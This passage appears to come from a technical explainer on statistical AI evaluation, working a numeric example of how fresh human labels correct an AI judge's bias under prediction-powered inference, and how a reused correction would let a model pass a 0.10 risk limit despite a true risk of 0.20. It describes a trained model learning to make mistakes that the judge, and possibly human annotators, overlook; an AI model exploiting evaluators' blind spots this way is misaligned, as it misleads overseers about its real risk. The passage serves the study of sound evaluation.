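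Human correction removes the shared bias from the estimated average if the labels come from the new model's answers. Suppose a model's risk is 0.20 both before and after training. Before training, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers, so its average loss is 0.26. After training, the model makes more of the mistakes that the judge overlooks, so the judge catches only 50% of failures and flags 5% of good answers, and its average loss falls to 0.14. Fresh human labels would show that the true risk is 0.06 above the judge's average, and adding this gap brings the estimate back to 0.20. Reusing the old gap of −0.06 would give an estimate of 0.08, and the model would pass a limit of 0.10 even though its true risk is twice that.

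With the correction, the judge in this example saves about half as many labels as before, because the squared correlation between its losses and the human ones falls from 0.53 to 0.27. If training has also taught the model to produce mistakes that human annotators overlook, the human labels will contain the same bias as the judge's scores, and PPI can't remove it.
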